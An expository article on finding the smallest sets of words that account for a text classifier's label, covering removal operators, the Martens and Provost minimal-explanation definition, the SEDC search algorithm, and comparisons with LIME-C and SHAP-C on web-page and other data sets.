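# The fewest words behind a text classification: removal sets, sufficient sets, anchors and counterfactual edits

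## Text classifiers and what it means to remove a word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters classify email, sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, and advertising firms run classifiers over web pages to keep their clients' ads away from pornography and hate speech. People who are affected by a particular decision, or have to defend it, often want a reason for it. One kind of reason is the smallest set of words in the document that accounts for its label. Researchers have defined "accounts for" in several exact ways, which can pick out different words in the same document. All of these definitions rely on removing or replacing words, so that operation must be defined too.

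### From words to a label

Most classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects documents with known labels, chooses a numerical description of each document (its features), and runs a training procedure that fits the classifier to the labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, start from logistic regression, which learns one weight for each feature and one constant. For a new document it multiplies each feature x by its weight w, adds up the products and adds the constant b:

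z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The number z is the score. Features with positive weights raise it, and features with negative weights lower it. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, and the classifier outputs the positive label when that probability exceeds a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to z being above 0. Developers can set a different threshold, for instance when one class is rare or one kind of error is more serious.

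The simplest features are word counts. A bag-of-words model records how often each word occurs in a document and ignores word order. The document becomes a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and almost all the entries are zero. Many systems also give rare words more weight. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost describe the usual scheme, which multiplies a word's count by log(n/nⱼ), where n is the number of documents in the collection and nⱼ is the number that contain the word.

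For example, a toy classifier could have a vocabulary of six words, with weights of +4 for "superb", +2 for "gripping", +1 each for "warm" and "clever", 0 for "but" and −1 for "slow", and a constant of −3.5. It labels a text positive when the score is above 0. The text "superb gripping warm clever but slow" scores 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 3.5 = 3.5, so its label is positive. An empty text scores −3.5, so negative is the default, the label a text receives without evidence. Martens and Provost point to the same asymmetry in web-page classification, where a page counts as unobjectionable unless its words are evidence of something else.

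A neural classifier first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. In a transformer, the dominant kind of neural network for language, each layer then uses a step called attention to update every token's vector with information from the other tokens. A last layer turns the result into a score for each class. "Superb" has no single weight in such a model, because its effect on the score depends on the words around it.

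### Why a list of weights is not enough

The six weights in the toy example are few enough to read off to see why the text was classified as positive. Real classifiers have far too many weights for that. According to Martens and Provost, they usually use tens of thousands to millions of words and phrases. Few of these matter to any one document. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) includes a test on newsgroup posts with a vocabulary of 41,356 features. The posts that the linear model classified as positive contained about 68 of these features on average. For a set of short texts about airlines, the vocabulary had 5,183 features, and the texts classified as positive contained about 8 on average.

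Leaving out the absent words makes the list readable, but the list still doesn't explain why the document got its label. Weights measure how far each word moves the score, while the label depends on whether the score crosses the threshold. The toy classifier's constant is −3.5, so removing "superb" lowers the text's score from 3.5 to −0.5 and makes the label negative. If the constant were 0 and the word weights were the same, removing "superb" would lower the score from 7 to 3 and the label would stay positive.

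Things get worse when features interact. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows this with very small examples. In one, the features A, B and C each equal 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the decision is yes when the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC is at least 1. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the features could be added. With all three present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Yet C has no influence on the decision, because it adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is already enough for a yes.

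Computing the Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is correct for C. But a second system, with the score A × B and the same threshold, gets the same three values. The decision changes in the first system only if both A and B are removed, whereas in the second it changes if either one is removed. The weights can't distinguish the two systems because they assign a number to each feature separately, and the systems differ in how they combine A and B.

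An explanation that consists of a set of words describes the effect of removing them together. Martens and Provost give the example of a web page that a classifier labelled as adult content. The label changes to non-adult if the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" are all removed. "Welcome" makes sense in that list because the front page of an adult site often welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Their explanations typically contained about a dozen words. The format suits text because readers understand individual words, and Martens and Provost accept that it works less well for classifiers whose features are not intelligible terms.

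### Five ways to remove a word

A removal operator is a rule for what the classifier receives when a word is removed. The right choice for text is not obvious, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that, in general, the absence of a feature is not straightforward to define. The table applies five operators to the word "superb" in the toy text.

| Operator | What takes the place of "superb" | Toy score | Label |
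|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing: the text is now "gripping warm clever but slow" | −0.5 | negative |
| Set to zero | The feature for "superb" gets the value 0 | −0.5 | negative |
| Mask token | A placeholder, which has no weight in this classifier | −0.5 | negative |
| Fill in with a language model | A word that fits the context, say "gripping" | 1.5 | positive |
| Allow any replacement | Whichever word in the vocabulary lowers the score most, here "slow" | −1.5 | negative |

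Researchers began replacing words instead of deleting them because deletion damages the text. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argued that deletion often leaves ungrammatical or invalid language, so they sampled likely substitutes from a language model. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages the classifier's output over the candidate words, weighting each by its probability. If p(v) is the probability that the language model gives to word v in the gap, and f(v) is the classifier's output with v in place, the output after "removal" is the sum of p(v) × f(v) over the candidates. The result therefore depends on the language model as well as the classifier.

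That dependence can defeat the purpose of removing a word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) blanked out "stepping" in a film review containing the phrase "a good stepping stone", and the language model gave "stepping" a probability of 0.9793. Filling the gap therefore puts the same word back nearly every time, and the classifier's output hardly changes, however much it depends on that word. Drawing substitutes without regard to the remaining words, an option that *Finding Structure in Language Models* also describes, would avoid this, but then the text may stop making sense again.

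If any replacement is allowed, the test is whether at least one permitted substitute changes the label. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) mentions a similar earlier method that chooses the substitute adversarially. In the toy classifier, replacement can produce every label change that deletion can, because "but" has weight 0 and replacing a word with "but" has the same effect as deleting it. Replacement can also change the label when deleting the same words does not. Deleting "gripping" and "warm" leaves a score of 0.5 and a positive label, while replacing both with "slow" gives −1.5 and a negative label.

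### Where deleting and zeroing part ways

The first two operators in the table give the same score, and they always will for a bag-of-words model of this kind, because the classifier receives only the vector of counts. Deleting every occurrence of a word makes its count 0 and leaves the other counts alone, which gives the same vector as setting the word's feature to zero. Either way, the word's product w × x drops out of the sum. Martens and Provost build their method on this fact, which also holds for nonlinear classifiers, since identical vectors get identical scores.

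The argument assumes that removing the word changes no other feature. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example breaks that assumption slightly. Their classifier gives a short film review a score of 0.833, which corresponds to a 0.70 probability of being positive. Two of its six features are the number of positive words and the logarithm of the text's length. Deleting "great" reduces the count of positive words from 3 to 2, which lowers the score by 2.5. It also shortens the text from 66 words and punctuation marks to 65, which lowers the score by another 0.01. The label changes to negative, almost entirely because of the first effect. In a classifier that divides every count by the length of the document, the effect of shortening the text could be larger.

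The two operators are completely distinct in a transformer, because its input encodes each word's position. *BERT* (2018), which introduced one of the most widely used transformers, describes the input for each token as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, the segment of text it belongs to and its position. Deleting "superb" from the toy text would move each of the other five words one place forward, so all five would enter the network with different position vectors. Zeroing the token vector of "superb" leaves the other words where they are and keeps its slot, which still contains a position vector and a segment vector.

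Even a blank slot, with a vector of all zeros, would not be neutral. In attention, each slot receives a weighted average of information from all the slots, with weights proportional to eˢ, where s measures how well two slots match. An all-zero vector gives s = 0 (ignoring constant terms), and e⁰ is 1, so the blank slot still reduces the weight on the real words. Removing a slot from the average requires a weight of exactly zero. Hase and colleagues tested doing this by changing the transformer's attention mask, which blocks chosen slots. The remaining words keep their original positions, so this also differs from deletion.

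Zeroing can also be partial. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies a word's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, where 0.25 shrinks the vector to a quarter of its length but keeps its direction, and 0 erases it. A mask token, by contrast, has its own embedding in a model like BERT, learned when the model was trained to predict hidden words. BERT's developers acknowledged that the token does not appear in fine-tuning, the later stage in which the model learns its classification task from labelled examples. A classifier built this way has therefore never been trained on a labelled text that contains a mask.

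Hase and colleagues tested how much the choice of operator matters by fine-tuning ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on two benchmarks, one for sentiment and one for whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, and removed the same tokens under every operator. Mask tokens and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On sentiment, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with attention masking. Filling in the removed tokens with a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. These results show that the operators are not interchangeable, but not which one is the right meaning of removal, since a classifier can stay accurate on a damaged text for good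 or bad reasons.

Researchers have not settled on one operator. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) replaced words with a made-up placeholder string when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model. They warn that such substitutions can skew predictions, which bears on whether altered texts are a fair test of a model. A word set is therefore meaningful only if its operator is specified. Removing "superb" changes the toy label if the operator is deletion, but not if a language model fills the gap with "gripping".

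Once the operator is fixed, there are still three different things to ask about a document:

- Which words, if removed, change the label? Under deletion, "superb" is enough in the toy text.
- Which words, if kept, preserve the label when all the others go? "Superb" is enough here too, with a score of 0.5, but "gripping", "warm" and "clever" together also score 0.5 without it.
- Which words, if rewritten, change the label? The answer has to include the new wording, because "slow" in place of "superb" makes the text negative and "gripping" in the same place does not.

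## Sets of words whose removal changes the label

A set of words in a document is a flipping set if removing them all changes the predicted label. Under deletion, {superb} is a flipping set of the toy text "superb gripping warm clever but slow". So is {superb, but}, although "but" contributes nothing to the score. A useful definition of an explanation has to exclude such unnecessary words, and the one Martens and Provost published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2014 does so with three conditions.

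### The definition

Let D be the document, W the set of distinct words in it, and C(D) the label that the classifier gives it. D \ E stands for the document with all the words in E removed. A set of words E explains the label if:

1. E ⊆ W (every word in E occurs in the document);
2. C(D \ E) ≠ C(D) (removing E changes the label);
3. no proper subset E′ of E has C(D \ E′) ≠ C(D) (removing only part of E leaves the label as it was).

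Condition 1 restricts the explanation to words that are in the document, although classifiers can also respond to the absence of a word. Martens and Provost point out that the path a document takes through a classification tree often includes tests for words the document doesn't contain. The condition also makes the search much smaller. One of the web pages whose classification they explained contained 36 of the 73,730 words in the vocabulary.

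Condition 2 depends on how words are removed, and Martens and Provost delete them. Condition 3 rules out {superb, but} because removing {superb} alone changes the label.

### Minimal and minimum

A flipping set is minimal if it meets condition 3, and minimum if no other flipping set has fewer words. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls these properties subset-minimal and cardinally minimal. Every minimum set is minimal, because a proper subset that also changed the label would have fewer words. However, a minimal set can have more words than another flipping set, so it isn't always minimum.

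The six words of the toy text form 64 sets, counting the empty one. Removing the set changes the label in 32 cases, but only two of these sets are minimal. One is {superb}, which is also the only minimum set. The other is {gripping, warm, clever}, whose weights also add up to 4, so removing all three gives −0.5 and restoring any one of them makes the score positive again.

The definition requires a minimal set, so both sets are valid explanations, but a reader who sees only one of them misses a word that mattered. The shortest set, {superb}, omits "gripping", and the longer set, {gripping, warm, clever}, omits "superb", the most influential word in the text.

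The minimal sets depend on the removal operator. If any word in the vocabulary may replace a removed word, "slow" lowers the score most, and there are five minimal sets: {superb}, {gripping, warm}, {gripping, clever}, {gripping, but} and {warm, clever}. "But" now appears in one of them because replacing a neutral word with a negative one lowers the score.

### Removing more words can restore the label

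Removing a set of words may change the label even though removing those words and a few more does not. Flipping by deletion is therefore not monotone, meaning that it does not always pass from a set to every larger set containing it. Removing "superb" from the toy text lowers the score to −0.5 and makes the label negative. Removing both "superb" and "slow" gives a score of 0.5 and a positive label, because "slow" was evidence for the negative label. Removing "warm" as well returns the score to −0.5 and makes the label negative again.

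This complicates the check for condition 3. The obvious test is to restore each word of a flipping set on its own and call the set minimal if every restoration brings back the original label. Martens and Provost restate their definition in roughly this form. They represent a set as a string of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each removed word, and require that changing any single 1 to 0 undoes the label change. For a set of 12 words, this takes 12 tests, while checking every non-empty proper subset takes 4,094.

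The short test can pass a set that isn't minimal. Suppose that removing {x} changes the label, removing {x, y, z} changes it, and removing any two of the three words does not. The set {x, y, z} passes the test because restoring any one word leaves two removed, which doesn't change the label. But it isn't minimal, because removing {x} alone also changes the label. A classifier that outputs "positive" when an odd number of the three words are present behaves this way. Stacked negations can have a similar effect, since each one reverses the meaning.

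A linear classifier with a single threshold cannot produce this case. If restoring a word brings back the original label, that word pushes the score toward that label. When this is true of every word in the set, restoring more than one pushes the score further in the same direction, so removing any proper subset leaves the label unchanged. The short test is therefore reliable for such classifiers, but it can fail when words interact.

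Starting with all the words and dropping one at a time is also reliable for any classifier if any replacement is allowed, including replacing a word with itself. A set that contains a smaller working set can then always change the label by making the same replacements and leaving its extra words alone, so flipping is monotone. Bassan and colleagues show that monotonicity is lost if the replacements are random and the label must change with at least a given probability. The procedure may then stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid one.

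### Documents with no flipping set

Some documents have no flipping set. The toy classifier gives "slow but warm" a score of −3.5. Removing "slow" raises the score to −2.5, the highest any deletion can achieve, so the text stays negative whatever is removed. The classifier labels even the empty text negative, so the negative label here does not depend on words that could be removed.

Martens and Provost avoid most of these cases by explaining only the labels other than the default, the "classes of interest", such as adult content for a web page. A flipping set then always exists, because removing every word produces the default label. Some subset of the words must therefore be a minimal flipping set.

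That subset may still be too large to be useful. Martens and Provost describe a page with so many weakly adult-related words that removing fewer than about 40 of them did not change its label. For such pages, they suggest showing the best partial set and the reason no short explanation exists.

They think a default label usually calls for a different kind of answer, and they distinguish three situations. The document may contain no words that the model uses, in which case the developers may need to extend the vocabulary. It may contain only evidence for the default label. Or it may contain evidence for the other label but stronger evidence for the default. Then a flipping set can exist even though removing every word leaves the label unchanged. The toy text "gripping warm clever slow" scores −0.5 and is negative, like the empty text, but removing "slow" makes it positive.

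In Martens and Provost's tests, the classifier wrongly labelled 46 adult pages as non-adult, and each page had a set of words whose removal changed the label to "adult". Removing "watch" and "bikini" was enough for one page with 198 features. A developer can use such a set to find the words that led the classifier to miss the adult content. But when the default label, non-adult, is correct, Martens and Provost expect the set to be fairly meaningless, because it would contain everything on the page except the offending words.

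If the empty text gets a different label from the document, a flipping set exists, but one may still exist if the labels are the same. For a linear classifier, we can find out by removing every word that supports the current label and checking whether the label changes. For neural networks and large collections of decision trees, Bassan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a flipping set exists is NP-hard when removal means setting features to zero.

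Explaining only a non-default class works well for spam and adult content, where a lack of evidence naturally means that the text doesn't belong to that class. It works less well for sentiment, because "negative" is as much a claim about a review as "positive" is, and an author may want a reason for either. The classifier still has a default, since it has to give the empty text some label, but that default depends on the constant in the score and may not mean anything to a reader.

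Two sentiment classifiers with the toy weights and constants of −0.5 and +0.5 score a review consisting of the word "slow" at −1.5 and −0.5, so both label it negative. Removing "slow" changes the scores to −0.5 and +0.5. The second classifier's decision therefore has the flipping set {slow}, while the first's has none, although both give the word the same weight and the review the same label. Declaring "negative" the class of interest would not help, because it would still be the first classifier's default. The reply by Martens and Provost works only if the class of interest is not the default, and nothing guarantees this in sentiment analysis.

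### More than two labels

When there are three or more labels, condition 2 accepts a change to any other label. A flipping set therefore explains why the text got this label rather than any other, but people often want to know why it got this label rather than a particular alternative.

Suppose a news classifier chooses the label with the highest score. An item contains "coach", which adds 3 to the score for sport, "shares", which adds 2 for business, and "minister", which adds 1 for politics. The label is sport, and removing "coach" changes it to business, so {coach} is the minimum flipping set. To explain why the label is sport rather than politics, we must remove both "coach" and "shares". Under the original definition, {coach, shares} is not minimal, because removing "coach" alone changes the label. It becomes minimal if condition 2 requires the new label to be politics and condition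 3 rules out only subsets whose removal also changes the label to politics.

If the removal must produce a particular target label, there may again be no set of words that works. For example, if an item has no words about politics, removing words might never make politics the highest-scoring label.

### Repeated words

Martens and Provost treat a document as a bag that can contain the same word several times, but their explanations are sets of distinct words, so removing a word removes all its occurrences. The toy classifier gives "gripping gripping warm clever" a score of 2.5. Removing both occurrences of "gripping" lowers the score to −1.5, so {gripping} is a flipping set of size one. If each occurrence counted separately, no single removal would change the label, and the smallest flipping sets would have two members, such as one "gripping" and "warm".

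Counting distinct words suits a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. In a transformer, two occurrences of "good" can have opposite effects if one follows "not", and removing both would hide the difference. The size of a flipping set therefore depends on whether the unit is a word or an occurrence.

### Many sets of the same size

A document can have several minimum flipping sets. The adult page whose six-word explanation included "welcome" and "enter" has at least two others, formed by replacing "enter" with "erotica" or "kinky". Martens and Provost found an average of 12 equally small sets per page for their linear model.

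The number of flipping sets can be far larger. Bassan and colleagues use a majority classifier to prove that the number of minimal sets that preserve a label can grow exponentially, and that classifier has just as many minimal flipping sets. If a text has 21 words and its label is positive as long as at least 11 remain, removing any 11 words changes the label but removing any 10 does not, so the text has 352,716 flipping sets of the smallest possible size.

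Ramon and colleagues break ties by choosing the set whose removal lowers the score the most, which they treat as a sign of confidence in the explanation. For the adult page, removing the set with "enter" lowers the score from 1.048 to −0.008, and removing the set with "kinky" lowers it to −0.065. Removing the set with "erotica" lowers it the most, to −0.101, so the rule selects that set. A reader who sees only this set could wrongly conclude that "enter" and "kinky" did not affect the classification, but a word's absence from one minimum set is weak evidence that the classifier ignored it.

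### What a search should return

A document can have many minimal sets, so the definition alone doesn't determine what an explanation program should output. Martens and Provost list five aims a user might have and distinguish three groups of users: customers who want a decision justified, managers who answer for the system, and developers who repair it. The table matches the aims to needs these users could have.

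| Aim | Answer for the toy text | Practical need |
|---|---|---|
| Find one minimum set | {superb} | A customer wants the shortest reason for a decision |
| Find all minimal sets | {superb} and {gripping, warm, clever} | A developer wants to know whether a suspicious word can play any part in the decision |
| Find all sets smaller than k | {superb}, if k is 3 | A manager wants every reason that is short enough to read |
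| Find a given number of sets, often one, as quickly as possible | Either set | An employee has to answer a complaint at once |
| Find as many sets as possible in a fixed time | Both sets, if time allows | A developer wants to collect explanations from many documents and look for patterns |

Martens and Provost did the last of these with 100 pages that the classifier had labelled as adult. They kept up to ten explanations for each page, which together used 810 different words. They then summarised the whole model by ranking the words by how often they occurred. The top three were "adult", "age" and "enter".

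The aims can conflict. Proving that a set is minimum means ruling out every smaller set, which may take too long for someone who needs a quick answer. A list of all the minimal sets of the 21-word text would run to hundreds of thousands of lines and be less informative to a developer than the sentence that describes the rule.

### The general counterfactual explanation

A flipping set is a special case of a counterfactual explanation, which Ramon and colleagues describe as a minimal set of changes to the feature values that changes the predicted outcome. The changes need not be removals. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation might be that an income 5,000 euros higher would have led to approval. As far as Ramon and colleagues knew, document classification was the first use of such explanations for classifiers.

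Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the general form of these explanations into the debate about automated decisions and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They consider how such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions.

The general definition of a counterfactual requires a measure of how far the changed input is from the original. Bassan and colleagues note that if the distance is the number of features that differ, finding the nearest counterfactual is the same as finding the smallest set of features whose change alters the prediction. Martens and Provost's definition allows only changes that remove words from the document.

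These restrictions make an explanation easy to state, because it is a list of words with no new values. They also leave some documents without an explanation. The toy classifier labels the one-word review "slow" negative, and deleting the word doesn't change the label, but replacing it with "superb" gives a score of 0.5 and a positive label.

A list of words to remove can be enough to understand or contest a decision. For example, the owner of a page labelled as adult can see that "welcome" contributed and object that the word is harmless. The list may not be enough to change a future decision. If a classifier rejects a job application because it detected no evidence of the required skills, the applicant needs to know what to add, but a flipping set lists only words to remove.

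## How flipping sets are searched for

The surest way to find a minimum flipping set is to test every set of words in order of size. A program removes each word on its own and checks the label, then does the same for each pair, each set of three, and so on. It skips any set that contains a flipping set it has already found. Martens and Provost call this a complete search. The first flipping set the program finds is minimum, because every smaller set has already failed to change the label. If the program runs to the end, it finds all the minimal flipping sets and no others. These guarantees hold for any classifier.

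The search is difficult because there are so many sets to test. A document with m distinct words has m!/(k!(m − k)!) sets of k words. The adult page whose explanation included "welcome" and "enter" had 36 words, and its smallest explanations had six. Ruling out every set of up to five words on that page takes 443,703 tests, and there are another 1,947,792 sets of six.

Ramon and colleagues timed a complete search on a classifier that predicted people's gender from the films they had watched. For a user with 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find a flipping set of six films. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round, which had more than 20 million sets to check. Martens and Provost recommend complete search only for naturally short texts, such as search queries and tweets.

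### Best-first search

Martens and Provost's own algorithm is called SEDC, for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It works with any classifier that outputs a score, and it uses the score to decide which sets to test next. For a positive label, the steps are:

1. Remove each word on its own. Report the words whose removal changes the label, and put the others on a list with the scores that result.
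2. Choose the set on the list whose removal gives the lowest score.
3. Form every set that adds one more word from the document to the chosen set, and discard those that contain a set already reported. This is the pruning step.
4. Remove each of the remaining sets. Report those that change the label and put the others on the list.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

SEDC's search is "best-first", meaning that it always expands the set with the lowest score on its list, even if it passed over that set earlier. A greedy search would keep adding words to a single set. Ramon and colleagues added a rule that the algorithm never expands the same set twice.

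The search needs very few tests when it doesn't have to go back. On the 36-word page, it then reaches a set of six after at most 36 + 35 + 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 = 201 tests.

### Why sorting the words is enough for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with one threshold, the first set SEDC finds is a minimum set. Martens and Provost prove this by contradiction, but there is also a short direct proof.

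Let cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ be the contribution of word i to the score z, and let the label be positive when z is above 0. Removing a set of words lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Number the words so that c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃ and so on, and let k be the smallest number for which

z − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) ≤ 0.

Removing the first k words therefore changes the label. Any set of m words, where m is less than k, contributes at most as much as the first m words, so removing it leaves a score of at least z − (c₁ + … + cₘ). This bound is above 0, because k is the smallest number of top words whose removal brings the score down to 0 or below. So no set with fewer than k words changes the label, and the first k words are a minimum set. If there is no such k, the same argument shows that the document has no flipping set.

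SEDC follows this order automatically. Removing the kth word brings the score from above 0 to 0 or below, so that word and the words before it all have positive contributions. In each round, the algorithm therefore expands the set of top words found so far, or one that ties with it, because that set has the lowest score on the list.

For example, suppose the toy classifier's constant is −0.5 instead of −3.5. The text "superb gripping warm clever but slow" then scores 6.5. Removing "superb", "gripping" and "warm" in that order lowers the score to 2.5, 0.5 and then −0.5. These three words are a minimum set because the two largest contributions add up to only 6, so removing any two words would not be enough.

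The proof covers word counts, weighted counts and features that only record whether a word is present, because in each case a word contributes a fixed amount to a given document's score. It also covers logistic regression, since turning the score into a probability doesn't change the order of the scores. Like the equivalence of deleting and zeroing, the proof requires that removing one word doesn't change the other words' features.

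### When words interact

The proof relies on the effect of removing a set being the sum of the effects of removing its members. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of removing a word can depend on which other words are still there. Suppose a document has four words, a, b, c and d, and a score of 0.90, and the label is positive when the score is above 0.5. Removing words gives these scores:

| Words removed | Score |
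|---|---|
| a | 0.70 |
| b, c or d (one of them) | 0.80 |
| a and b, or a and c | 0.65 |
| a and d | 0.60 |
| b and c | **0.40** |
| b and d, or c and d | 0.75 |
| a, b and d | **0.45** |
| a, c and d | 0.55 |
| a, b and c | **0.35** |

The words b and c act like synonyms. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.10, because the other still provides the same evidence, but removing both lowers it by 0.50. The minimum flipping set is {b, c}.

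A greedy search starts with a, which has the largest effect on its own. It then adds d, for a score of 0.60, and then b, for a score of 0.45. The resulting set, {a, b, d}, is minimal but not minimum.

Best-first search begins in the same way and reports {a, b, d}. The lowest score left on the list is 0.55, for {a, c, d}. Only b can be added to that set, and the pruning step discards the result because it contains {a, b, d}. The algorithm then returns to {a, b}, tests {a, b, c}, which scores 0.35, and reports that set. But {a, b, c} isn't minimal, because removing b and c is enough. The pruning step can't prevent this error, since it only discards sets that contain a set already found, and the search hasn't tested {b, c} yet. It tests {b, c} eleventh, only after returning to the single word b, while a complete search in alphabetical order would have tested it eighth.

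Martens and Provost describe two repairs. The first, which they never needed in their experiments, tries to drop words from every reported set. It would reduce {a, b, c} to {b, c}. The second tries to exchange two words in a set for one word outside it, then three for two, and so on. It would turn {a, b, d} into {b, c} by exchanging a and d for c. In a long document, however, the number of possible exchanges is very large.

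The proof can also fail for linear classifiers with more than two classes. The label is the class with the highest score, and removing a word can lower several scores at once. In the news item from the previous section, "coach" adds 3 to the score for sport and "shares" adds 2 to the score for business. Suppose the item also contains "season", which adds 4 to both, so that sport leads by 7 to 6. "Season" contributes most to the score for sport, but removing it lowers both scores equally and leaves sport ahead by 3 to 2. The label changes to business only when "coach" is removed too, although removing "coach" alone would have been enough.

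SEDC would find {coach}, because it tests every single word first, but it can make the same mistake with larger sets. When each class has one linear score, the mistake can be avoided by sorting the words by their contribution to the lead over one rival class, finding the smallest set that eliminates that lead, and repeating this for each rival. Each lead is itself a linear score, so the proof applies to it, and the smallest of the resulting sets is a minimum set. This remedy doesn't carry over to systems that combine the votes of many two-class models.

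### SEDC on web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on a data set of 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a firm that helps advertisers avoid objectionable pages. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes. One was linear, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF), which scores a document by its similarity to certain training documents and so lets words interact. The linear model classified 96.2 per cent of the test pages correctly and the RBF model 93.3 per cent.

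They allowed up to 30 words in an explanation. The results were:

| | Linear model | RBF model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The RBF model took longer because each classification was slower, not because the search backtracked more often. The time needed to explain a page is roughly the number of tests multiplied by the time the classifier takes for each one, which matters for neural networks. Longer explanations also take more time to find. For one page with 180 features, the explanation needed 35 words, and the search took 53 seconds even with the linear model.

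The averages cover only pages for which the search found a set within the limit, so they exclude the pages with the most evidence. The proof guarantees that the sizes are the smallest possible for the linear model, but the sizes for the RBF model are upper bounds, because the search could have missed smaller sets.

Martens and Provost tried to find out how often this happened by exchanging words in the explanations they had found. This shortened fewer than 1 per cent of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation. The result is encouraging, but the test could have missed many smaller sets on longer pages, because Martens and Provost skipped any exchange with more than 5,000 combinations to check. By their own count, exchanging three words in a 100-word document gives 147,440 combinations.

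They also tried branch-and-bound, which records the size of the smallest set found so far and discards all larger candidates. This can in principle eliminate large parts of the search, but in their experiment it left the set sizes unchanged and saved no time. With the RBF model, the average time to the first explanation rose from 169 to 183 seconds.

Searching each document separately is useful because a short, fixed list of words would leave many pages unexplained, even if some of those words are strong evidence on any page. Martens and Provost found that a fixed list would need more than 2,000 of the linear model's highest-weighted words to explain even half of the pages in their sample. The pages' vocabulary varied too much for a shorter list to work, and some of the explanations were entirely in Spanish.

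Pages that the linear model had wrongly labelled as adult were easier to explain than pages it had correctly labelled as adult. The search explained 90.3 per cent of the errors, using 9.2 words on average, and 76.0 per cent of the correct labels, using 15.3 words on average. This is useful because people are most likely to question errors.

### Removing words in the order of an importance score

Sorting words by weight works for a linear classifier, so one could approximate a nonlinear classifier with a linear one and sort the words by its weights. Ramon and colleagues built two algorithms, LIME-C and SHAP-C, on this idea and compared them with SEDC.

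LIME-C uses LIME to assign an importance score to each word. LIME makes many copies of the document, with different words removed at random, and gets the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the importance scores. SHAP-C uses SHAP, which also fits a linear model but chooses the copies and their weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Both algorithms then remove words from the document, most important first, until the label changes.

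Ramon and colleagues ran the three algorithms on 13 data sets, three of them text, with a linear and a nonlinear model for each. The text models were support vector machines, and the nonlinear models for the other data were small neural networks. They used 5,000 altered copies for each explanation, which could contain up to 30 features. SEDC stopped once it had found one flipping set or expanded 50 sets.

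For the linear models, all three algorithms had the same median size on every data set, so the approximate rankings were usually as good as the exact one. The next table shows the results for the nonlinear models on the three text data sets and on two others where the algorithms differed. Each cell lists SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C in that order.

| Data set | Explained (%) | Median size | Median time (seconds) |
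|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about airlines | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 1.35 / 0.13 |
| Tweets classified by topic | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.67 / 0.15 |
| Newsgroup posts | 99.5 / 98.9 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.09 / 2.16 / 2.53 |
| Facebook likes | 70.3 / 92.7 / 89.7 | 4 / 3 / 3 | 0.19 / 0.51 / 1.06 |
| Ratings on a dating site | 77.0 / 81.7 / 72.3 | 2 / 4.2 / 5 | 0.39 / 1.02 / 1.42 |

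On text, the explanations were almost equally good, and SEDC was the fastest. Easy documents alone don't account for the small sizes, at least for the newsgroup posts, because an algorithm that removed words at random, keeping only the removals that lowered the score, produced explanations with a median size of 8 for the same nonlinear model.

SEDC had more trouble with the Facebook data. Ramon and colleagues explain that for some nonlinear models, removing any single feature leaves the score unchanged. SEDC then picks a feature at random, and the same can happen in the next round. After a few bad choices, it reaches the limit of 50. LIME avoids this problem by scoring copies of the instance with many features removed at once. If two features can substitute for each other, some copies will lack both, and their scores show that the pair matters.

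The sizes and times in the table cover only the cases that all three algorithms explained, so they leave out those where SEDC failed. SEDC's running time ranged from 0 to 212 seconds, while the other two never took more than 9. Ramon and colleagues conclude that LIME-C is the best choice overall because it is more consistent. But SEDC did better on text in their experiments, although the documents were short and none of the text classifiers was a neural network.

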